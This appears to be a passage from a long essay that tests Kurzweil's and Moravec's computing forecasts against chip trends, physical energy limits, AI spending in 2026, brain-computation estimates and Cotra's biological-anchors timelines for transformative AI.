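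The four paradigm changes in computing so far fit an endless series, but they also fit the lower part of one large S-curve. Modis's general claim is as hard to refute as Kurzweil's, since any renewed growth can count as the start of another S-curve. Modis left himself this option in 2012, when he wrote that internet use outside America and Europe would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years, and that a new phase of growth would come later. To make a testable claim, a forecaster has to name a ceiling or a date in advance and base it on something other than the curve, such as the physics of the device.

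### Trends that stopped

Processor clock speeds rose exponentially until 2004 and then nearly stopped rising. Kurzweil's 2005 book showed them rising until 2016, based on projections from the chip industry's 2002 roadmap. According to MIRI, actual speeds fell far short. The industry had missed a change only two years away, so expertise in a technology doesn't guarantee a good forecast even over short periods. However, the amount of computation per dollar kept growing, which supports Kurzweil's view that growth in a broad measure can outlast the trends that contribute to it.

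Growth in DRAM chip capacity slowed in stages, so no single year marked the end of the trend. For 20 years, manufacturers quadrupled capacity every three years, which is a doubling every year and a half. From 1998 capacity doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Someone who extended the old trend from 1998 to 2010 would have expected eight doublings instead of the actual five, so their forecast of capacity would have been eight times too high.

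The price of hard disk storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed fairly flat for the next few years. Companies that had planned on ever cheaper storage struggled to offer their services at the prices they had expected. A regression line would have predicted a quick return to the old trend. The random walk allows for the lasting effect of the flood, but not easily for the flat years that followed. With the drift and volatility that Farmer and Lafond measured for hard disks, there is only about a 1% chance that the price would not fall over three years, so the drift had probably changed. Their 53 records contain several such breaks, which is one reason the actual forecast errors were larger than a simple random walk implies. But knowing how often trends break on average across many technologies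 gives little help in judging whether a particular trend, such as the price of AI chips, is about to change.

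## What drives the growth: research, new designs and money

Whether a trend is about to end depends on what has kept it going. Kurzweil attributes ever cheaper computing to feedback, in which engineers use today's computers to design better ones. Randy Isaac of IBM, whose view Kurzweil rejected in 2001, thought the chip industry kept to Moore's law because everyone in it expected to. On Kurzweil's account, the trend should continue as long as engineers can find better designs, while on Isaac's it should last only as long as companies can afford to meet the expectation.

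### Roadmaps and research budgets

From the early 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers published shared roadmaps. These set out target sizes for chip features up to fifteen years ahead, and the problems to solve before reaching them. A new factory needs printing machines, chemicals and design software that work at the same scale, and different companies make them. No supplier wants to finish its part years before the others are ready, so a common timetable helps them all.

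Roadmaps can't explain the whole trend. By Nordhaus's figures, price-performance grew by more than half every year from 1945 to 1955, before anyone had made an integrated circuit. Targets do help explain why transistor counts rose so evenly, though they don't guarantee success, as the industry found with clock speeds. If companies aim to double the count every two years and spend whatever that takes, the curve stays smooth even as the work gets harder, and the added difficulty shows up only in their research budgets.

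Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how those budgets grew. They defined

research productivity = growth rate of transistor density ÷ effective number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip makers and equipment suppliers by the wage of a skilled worker. The count therefore includes spending on computers and laboratories, converted into the number of people the same money would have hired. From 1971 to 2014, transistor density grew at a steady 35% a year (a natural-log rate), while the effective number of researchers rose more than 18-fold. Research productivity fell by the same factor, halving about every ten years.

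This is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's assumption of constant returns to knowledge. Under that assumption, 18 times the effort should have made density grow 18 times as fast, but its growth rate didn't change. The figures also give a rough value for a, the exponent for those returns in the model of self-feeding growth. Density rose about 3-million-fold over the period, and the extra effort just offset the growing difficulty, so 3,000,000<sup>1−a</sup> = 18 and a is about 0.8. At that value, exponential growth requires ever more research effort. If effort had stopped growing in 2014, density would have risen about 80-fold over the next twenty years instead of 1,000-fold.

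Chip researchers also worked on speed, power consumption and manufacturing, which density doesn't measure. But these other benefits would have to have grown enormously to explain an 18-fold decline, and clock speed, one of the most obvious, stopped improving during the period.

Better computers clearly helped, since nobody could lay out a chip with billions of transistors by hand, but their help did not keep up with the growing difficulty of the problems. The trend continued largely because of money. Cheaper chips found more uses, sales rose, and companies could pay for more research. Kurzweil included this loop in his theory and expected it to speed up growth, but in chip density it only kept growth from slowing.

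### More processors and more specialized ones

Once Dennard scaling ended, smaller transistors no longer brought higher clock speeds, and designers began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. The benchmarks that Coyle and Hampton collected show the effect. Scores for speed on a single task improved more slowly from about 2005, while scores for the number of tasks completed in a given time kept rising at nearly the old rate until about 2015.

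More cores speed up a single task only if programmers can divide it. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a program that must run in sequence limits the total speedup. If that part takes a tenth of the time, even an unlimited number of processors can make the program at most ten times as fast.

Neural networks suit parallel hardware unusually well because they mostly multiply large grids of numbers, called matrices, and a chip can do many of the multiplications at the same time. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits for matrix multiplication, called tensor cores, to its chips. An ordinary core on such a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third in each clock cycle. A first-generation tensor core did 64 of these steps per cycle, multiplying two four-by-four matrices and adding a third.

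Specialized circuits also save energy by moving data less. According to Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, a 16-bit calculation takes about 0.15 trillionths of a joule, while reading a single bit from main memory takes about 5 trillionths. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore costs about 500 times as much energy as calculating with it, so a design that uses each number many times after fetching it has a large advantage. (CMOS is the standard way of building silicon chips.)

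*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) tracks progress across 102 Nvidia data center chips released from 2007 to 2025. The table gives doubling times.

| | All 102 chips | Best chip each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit calculations per second | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.3–3.4 years | 2.7 years |
| Price at release | 5.0 years | 3.4 years |
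| Power consumption | 15 years | 8.5 years |

The best chip's speed rose by 69% a year, but its price rose by 23% a year, so a dollar bought only about 37% more speed each year. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write data, grew much more slowly than speed, and a chip that has to wait for data can't reach its advertised speed.

Some of the gains can't happen again. Nvidia raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold by introducing 16-bit hardware in 2016 and tensor cores a year later. Using shorter numbers brought a further gain, but according to Epoch AI, 8-bit numbers are already widely used for running AI models, and for training them at the major laboratories, so the length can be halved only a few more times. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", a popular measure of Nvidia's progress, for comparing 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer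 ones. Huang's law gives a growth rate nearly double theirs.

Specialization has also taken resources from other uses. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips, which matters for much scientific work, has fallen since 2022. A scientist running 64-bit climate simulations and a company training a language model would therefore see quite different trends in the same series of chips.

Designers could specialize chips somewhat further. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Ho and colleagues assume that at least a third of these are mainly for such arithmetic, and estimate that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800, which suggests a tenfold overhead. Designers can't remove all of it, because a chip also needs circuits to control the multipliers.

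Peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Was this the sixth paradigm?

In 2001, Kurzweil named several possible successors to the flat silicon chip, including optical, DNA and quantum computing, but his main example was carbon nanotube circuits. In a talk that Edge published in the early 2000s, he expected computing to become three-dimensional in 10 or 15 years. Kurzweil (2007) said that a nanotube-based circuit was due on the market the following year.

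Nearly two decades later, the main AI chips still use silicon transistors, though parts of the chips have become three-dimensional. Their transistors have fins that stand up from the surface, which greatly reduces leakage, and the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia has used since 2016 is made of stacked memory chips. But the circuits that do the calculating still lie mostly side by side. When Nvidia's chips reached the largest area that manufacturing machines could print at once, the company joined two of them edge to edge. Heat is one reason not to stack calculating circuits, because a stack produces heat throughout its volume but can lose it only through its surface.

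Kurzweil's looser description of the sixth paradigm, as massively parallel computing in three dimensions, was right about the parallelism. He was also right that a successor tends to start in another market. Graphics chips were sold for video games before AI researchers adopted them, much as transistors had a market in portable radios.

Even so, I would be a stretch to call these chips a new paradigm in the sense his argument needs.

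Specialized chips are still integrated circuits, Kurzweil's fifth paradigm. They gain their advantage by arranging the same kind of transistor differently and handling a narrower range of tasks, so they share the physical limits of other silicon chips. Someone who counts them as the sixth paradigm therefore can't assume that a new S-curve with a much higher ceiling has begun.

### The physical room left

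Ho and colleagues estimated how much computation chips of the present kind could ever get from a joule of energy. A chip loses energy mainly by switching transistors and by charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

Here Q is the heat from one switch, and N is the number of switches an operation needs. Each switch charges at least one wire. C is a wire's capacitance per meter, L is the average wire length, and V is the voltage.

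Thermodynamics limits how small Q can be. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, and a reliable switch probably needs 10 to 100 times as much. The wires are harder to improve. Their capacitance per meter hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, and the industry's 2022 roadmap forecasts no reduction over the following 15 years. It also forecasts that the spacing between transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037.

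Ho and colleagues assigned a plausible range to each quantity and arrived at a central estimate of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule. This is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, after adjusting for the difference in precision. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so the true multiple could easily be 40 or 1,000.

The estimated room for improvement, a 200-fold gain, is nearly eight doublings. The energy efficiency of graphics chips had doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace they would reach the limit in the early 2040s. Among the best Nvidia chips of each year, 16-bit operations per watt doubled every 1.6 years, which would bring them to the limit by about 2034. If the estimate is off by a factor of five, the first date shifts by about six years and the second by about four.

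Energy also limits how cheap computing can become. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If the chip were free, computing would be only 11 times cheaper. If it were also 200 times as energy-efficient, computing would be about 2,300 times cheaper, which is roughly 19 years of progress at the recent rate of 49% a year. Real chips will never be free, so the possible reduction is smaller unless electricity gets cheaper.

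This is enough for $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain, by Kurzweil's estimate, but not enough to reach his later milestones. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of all human brains, 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second, around 2049. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a machine that fast would draw about 43 gigawatts even with 4-bit arithmetic, more than New York State uses at its peak. The cubic inch of nanotubes he described, a million times as powerful as a brain, would draw about 4 megawatts at the same efficiency.

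Those forecasts require a different physical technology. Ho and colleagues left out several candidates, including nanotubes, optical connections and reversible computing, which recovers most of a circuit's energy instead of releasing it as heat. Landauer's limit doesn't apply to reversible operations, but engineers would have to substantially redesign circuits to use them.

### How much is price and how much is spending

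The computing used to train the largest AI models has grown far faster than falling prices alone would allow. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar has grown only 1.49-fold a year since 2023.

These factors multiply, so each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. Cheaper chips supply log 1.49 ÷ log 5, or about a quarter, and bigger budgets supply nearly all the rest. With a constant budget, developers would need about four years to achieve the growth they now get in one.

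The periods don't match exactly, but Epoch AI also split the growth by counting chips instead of dollars, with a similar result.

| Source of growth in training compute | Factor per year | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 | about a quarter |
| More chips | 1.69 | about two-fifths |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 | about a third |

Training compute for the largest models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. The amount of compute a dollar buys grows 49% a year, so falling prices alone would have taken 23 years to produce that increase. A forecaster in 2020 who correctly predicted chip prices but assumed constant budgets would have underestimated the training compute of the largest models in 2026 by a factor of nearly a thousand.

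Kurzweil expected spending to rise, and cheaper computing is part of the reason it became worth spending so much. But his published dates depend on what $1,000 buys, and budgets can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year for nearly as long as prices can keep falling. At that rate, the cost of a training run would grow from $1 billion to $43 billion in three years and $1.8 trillion in six. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) had found slower growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Chips and staff were then the largest costs, and energy was only 2 to 6% of the total.

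Training runs also can't keep getting longer, because at some point a developer could get a better model by starting later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and developers don't make up for it with more chips. Without the contribution from longer runs, 5-fold growth would fall to about 3.3-fold.

### Money, power and chips in 2026

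The very large companies investing in AI can no longer pay for all of this investment out of current income, though they remain very profitable and can borrow. Wall Street's forecast of their capital spending for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Epoch AI estimated that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their cash from operations by 23%, so that spending would exceed this cash around the third quarter. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that it did so by the second quarter.

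The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about 6-fold. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and the data do not yet include sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Multiplying the growth factors for spending (1.70) and price-performance (1.49) gives almost exactly the 2.5-fold growth. The match is partly luck, because capital spending also pays for buildings and for computing unrelated to AI. Still, the calculation gives a rough idea of what would happen to growth if spending slowed.

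| Growth in spending | Growth in new computing per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% a year, as now | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| 23% a year, in line with cash flow | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| None | 1.5-fold | 21 months |

The largest training runs have grown twice as fast each year as the supply of new computing, so they take a growing share of it. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading models, so their developers can still increase their share somewhat. Once they can't, the supply would have to grow faster for training runs to keep growing at the same rate. Epoch AI writes that, with AI capital spending approaching $1 trillion a year, this "would require dramatic economic changes".

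Electric power is a constraint as well as money. A January 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compared the power capacity of the world's AI computing to New York State's peak demand. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency improves by 29 to 55% a year, the range implied by the doubling times above, power use must grow 1.6- to 1.9-fold a year. After five years, AI would need roughly 11 to 27 times as much power. The record for a single data center's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

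In 2025, chip production was limited by shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors, rather than by a shortage of the processors themselves. Manufacturers can increase the supply of both, but only by building more factories.

These construction projects are a better guide to the next year or two than an extrapolated curve. A data center that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so forecasters can see much of the coming supply under construction. The largest in operation, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

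### AI as a source of research effort

Human researchers did most of the work behind the past trend, and their number grew slowly. If AI systems take over the research, effort could grow with the supply of computing instead. With a at about 0.8, growth becomes faster than exponential if research effort rises in proportion to W, the level of the technology, raised to any power above 0.2. Kurzweil's feedback could therefore become important in the future even if it explains past growth poorly.

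Published evidence shows that AI gives useful but limited help with chip design. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), by Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google, reported that an AI system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, with results as good as human engineers' or better. Other researchers disputed the comparison after older optimization methods did well in their own tests, and Google replied that these researchers had not trained the system properly. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming Google chip and shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Gains of this size are worth having at Google's scale, but it would take many of them to change a trend of 49% a year.

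AI is doing much more of the work in AI research, which is mostly programming and experiments. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. This measures an input to research, not its output. Doubling every month would mean about 4,000-fold growth in a year, so this pace can't last long.

Even if AI does a large share of the work, research may not go much faster. Amdahl's reasoning about processors applies here, because the work that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and each further reduction in the human share would bring a larger speedup. The gain could be larger if AI also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller if it takes on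 projects that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing. Experiments also need chips, and a faster researcher still has to wait for training runs to finish.

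## Comparing computers with the brain

To predict a date for machine intelligence from the trend in computing prices, a forecaster must also know how much computing power machine intelligence requires. Moravec and Kurzweil based that figure on the computing power of the human brain. Nobody can measure the brain's computing power directly, because neurons don't execute instructions that could be counted. Each estimate therefore depends on a view about which neural processes matter for thinking.

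### Scaling up from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot builders had written programs that do some of the same work. About a million nerve fibers lead from the retina to the brain. Moravec assumed that each one reports edges and movement in its own patch of the image ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1 million × 10, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for the whole brain.

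The answer changes with the measure of size. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier estimate that also gave the retina a billion operations per second but scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume. It came to 10<sup>13</sup>, ten times lower. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), looked at scaling by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and found factors from a thousand to a million. (A synapse is a connection between two neurons.)

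Moravec's starting figure is also doubtful, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. As Carlsmith points out, it can also anticipate movement, adapt to different lighting and signal that something expected has failed to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use roughly 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from these networks to the whole brain gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. But the networks may well use far more computation than the task requires, since their designers were trying to make accurate predictions, not to save computation.

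Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov's brain could play chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a hundredth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible. Phones later played better chess than Deep Blue with a small fraction of its computing power, so the 1997 match depended as much on the chess programs of the time as on Kasparov's brain.

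### Counting signals between neurons

Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> is based on 200 calculations per second for each connection between neurons. He assumes that the connections do most of the computing and that all of them always work at full speed. He called the result "conservatively high".

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a more careful count of this kind. Neurons communicate by electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it can make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith puts the number of synapses at 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>, which is one to ten times Kurzweil's figure, but thinks that an average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second, so about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes cross synapses each second.

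A simple model needs about one FLOP to represent a spike's effect on the next neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100, in case the effect is more complex. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for the "decision" whether to fire. Each calculation gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. At Carlsmith's firing rates, Kurzweil's figure equals 200 to 2,000 calculations for every spike that crosses a connection, which is generous compared with Carlsmith's 1 to 100 FLOPs.

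The count leaves out most of the brain's chemistry. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell can affect behavior only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets the signals right can ignore the rest. He expects learning to fit within the same range, and slower or less precise forms of signaling to add little. Some neuroscientists disagree. One research group needed a deep neural network to reproduce the behavior of a single neuron in detail, and if every neuron required a model like that, matching the brain would take about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. The true figure could also be lower than 10<sup>13</sup>, since many neurons are noisy or redundant.

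Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is needed below 10%. He compares estimating this from the brain to counting the bricks in an old bridge to see how many a new one needs. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

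### Vision, energy, communication and memory

Carlsmith used three other methods as checks. One compares the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes images, with an image-recognition program. The program uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s to classify ten images a second, roughly as fast as a person. To scale this up to the whole brain, he had to make guesses, which he calls "very made-up", about what share of the visual cortex does this kind of work and how much more computation a program as good as a person would use.

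Another check uses the brain's power consumption, which is about 20 watts. If every operation erased one bit, Landauer's principle would allow a computer using that much power at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. This isn't a strict limit, because the brain might compute in ways that erase few bits, but several of the experts thought the brain's real figure was far below it.

The remaining method measures how fast the brain moves information, because processors sit idle while they wait for data. AI Impacts used a benchmark that counts how many links in a network a computer can follow per second, and treated each spike crossing a synapse as one link. Supercomputers that can follow as many links as the brain have 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that the brain's communication was no better than that of a V100, a single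 Nvidia chip with about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. His estimate is at least a hundred times lower.

| Estimate | FLOP/s for one brain |
|---|---|
| Moravec, retina scaled by volume | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Kurzweil, connections at 200 calculations a second | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Carlsmith, spikes and firing decisions | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Neural-network models of the retina, scaled up | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> |
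| Visual cortex, scaled up | 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Communication, AI Impacts | 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Communication, Christiano | 10<sup>14</sup> or less |
| Energy limit | at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

Memory could change the comparison more than any of these. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations per second, so by Carlsmith's central figure one chip is probably fast enough. But it has 80 gigabytes of memory, and storing one byte per synapse would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 to 12,500 chips. At $30,000 a chip, that raises the cost from $30,000 to between $38 million and $375 million. People who simulate brains do face this problem. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the strengths of his simulated synapses, and had to regenerate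 the model's anatomy at every time step. No one knows whether an AI system needs to store that much, since it doesn't have to copy the brain's wiring.

### How far an error moves the date

Carlsmith's range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> covers four orders of magnitude. Kurzweil thought this kind of error would hardly move his dates. If price-performance doubles every year, it takes 13 years to improve enough to go from the bottom of the range to the top. At the recent rate for AI chips, 1.49-fold a year, it takes 23 years.

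The table shows when $1,000 buys each amount of computing, first on Kurzweil's 2001 curve and then on an extension of actual AI chip prices. The extension starts at the beginning of 2026, when $1,000 could buy at most 1.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> 8-bit operations per second.

| Computing needed (FLOP/s) | Kurzweil's curve | Actual prices, growing 1.49-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup>, Carlsmith's low end | 2013 | already passed |
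| 10<sup>14</sup>, Moravec | 2016 | already passed |
| 10<sup>15</sup>, probably enough according to Carlsmith | 2019 | 2030 |
| 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, Kurzweil | 2023 | 2037 |
| 10<sup>17</sup>, Carlsmith's high end | 2025 | 2041 |
| 10<sup>21</sup>, probably more than enough | 2036 | 2065 |

With real prices, choosing Moravec's figure instead of Kurzweil's changes the date by more than a decade. The last row is hardly a forecast, because reaching 10<sup>21</sup> would take a different technology. Even if chips of the present kind were free and reached their estimated physical limit, $1,000 would buy roughly 10<sup>17</sup> 8-bit operations per second.

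### Brain-scale machines already exist

Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010. The fastest machine at the end of that year, China's Tianhe-1A, reached 2.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, about an eighth of his figure for the brain. Tianhe-2 passed that figure in 2013, so his forecast was only about three years early. He was much further off in expecting a $1,000 machine to match the brain between 2020 and 2023. By his own later figure, a $1,000 machine in 2023 was still about 150 times short of a brain.

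Moravec's forecast for cheap hardware has held up better. He expected machines with the necessary power to be cheap in the 2020s, and $1,000 now buys about the 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second he thought necessary. The match is loose, because an instruction on a general-purpose processor can do more work than a single multiplication on an AI chip. He had earlier forecast 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. By 2020, a V100 cost about $10,000 and was up to ten times as fast.

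Uncertainty about the brain's computing power now hardly matters to anyone with a large budget. The data center Colossus 2 can do about 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> 16-bit operations per second, which is equivalent to 75,000 brains by Kurzweil's estimate and 15 million by Moravec's. It exceeds even the level that Carlsmith thought would very probably be enough for one brain.

Machines passed Moravec's figure in about 2005 and Kurzweil's in 2013. Human-level AI did not follow at either point, so having the hardware to run a mind was not enough to produce one.

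### What it takes to train a mind

A neural network gets its abilities from training, which means running it a huge number of times and adjusting it after each batch of attempts. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to recognize one picture but took 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times more. Forecasting when somebody could create a human-level system therefore requires an estimate of the computation needed to train it, which Moravec and Kurzweil leave out of their calculations.

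In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would raise the world's economic growth from about 3% to about 30% a year. She used several quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors.

The simplest anchor is the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, that is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. AI systems learn much less efficiently than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and the game-playing system AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. To account for this, Cotra raised the figure about a thousandfold, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily".

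Evolution is at the other extreme. Animals have had neurons for roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. Cotra assumed that an average of 10<sup>21</sup> creatures were alive at any time, mostly about as complex as a tiny worm, each performing 10,000 FLOP/s. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. This counts only nervous systems. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment, which could add many orders of magnitude.

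Most of Cotra's weight is on anchors between these two. They take the size of the AI system from the brain, and the amount of training from what researchers had measured in neural networks:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the system performs in one second of thinking at human speed. Cotra set it at about 10<sup>16</sup>, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient. D is the number of training examples, which grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the network. She expected about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain, and her results imply roughly 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> examples.

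H, the "horizon length", is how long the system has to act before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for running a research project. With a horizon of 30 seconds, the formula gives 10<sup>16</sup> × 30 × 3 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, and a horizon of five years raises this to about 5 × 10<sup>37</sup>. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

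The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. The human genome contains about 750 million bytes of information, and evolution only had to find a good genome rather than every connection in the brain. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact system.

| Anchor | Typical training FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>27</sup> | 5% |
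| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to years | 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup> | 45% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% |

Cotra then projected chip prices, spending and improvements in training methods, and worked out when each amount would become affordable. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

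Two years later, Cotra (2022) moved these dates earlier in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, giving a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with even odds around 2040. She did so mainly because she now required less of the AI. She thought a system able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could then develop the remaining capabilities, and that such a system might need only short-horizon training. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

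In January 2026, she gave a 10% chance on the blog Planned Obsolescence that AI would take over nearly all AI research by the end of the year. The following month, in the blog post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called her January forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative".

### The dispute over the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), written as a dialogue, opens with an imaginary Moravec in 1988 projecting strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and AI programs use computing so differently that we can't estimate how much one needs from how much the other uses. The brain also uses about 20 watts of power, he wrote, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He expected new methods to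 change the computing requirement long before anyone could afford the amounts in Cotra's larger anchors. For separate reasons, he also thought her dates were too late.

His comparison with electric power is a good argument against the lifetime anchor, which takes its total directly from biology. It is less effective against the anchors based on brain-sized networks, since researchers had measured how the training of real networks grows with size. But the network size still comes from an estimate of the brain, and a tenfold error in that estimate makes the training estimate wrong by a factor of about 60, because a larger network needs both more computation per example and more examples.

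Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the biological anchors method. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended it as a way to set limits on when machine intelligence will arrive. He argued that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so a search on the same scale ought to succeed again, and researchers who understand something should need a smaller search. If the method only sets limits, Yudkowsky's point about new methods is not an objection to it, because better methods would only make the date earlier.

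However, a limit on the computation needed sets a limit on the date only if computing keeps growing. Colossus 2 would need about two trillion years to perform 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model added little to the assumption that Moore's law continues. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that her model is still useful because it turns this one into a date. He is right about the lower anchors. But the date from the evolution anchor depends almost entirely on the assumption, since chips will be near their physical limits within a couple of decades.

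Alexander's explanation for why the 2050s came to look too late depends on another number, the yearly gain in training efficiency. Cotra had assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated a threefold gain each year. Combined with faster growth in the computing used, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year, not the 3.6-fold that her kind of model assumed. When another analyst put Epoch AI's numbers into an updated version of the model, the forecast moved to 2030.

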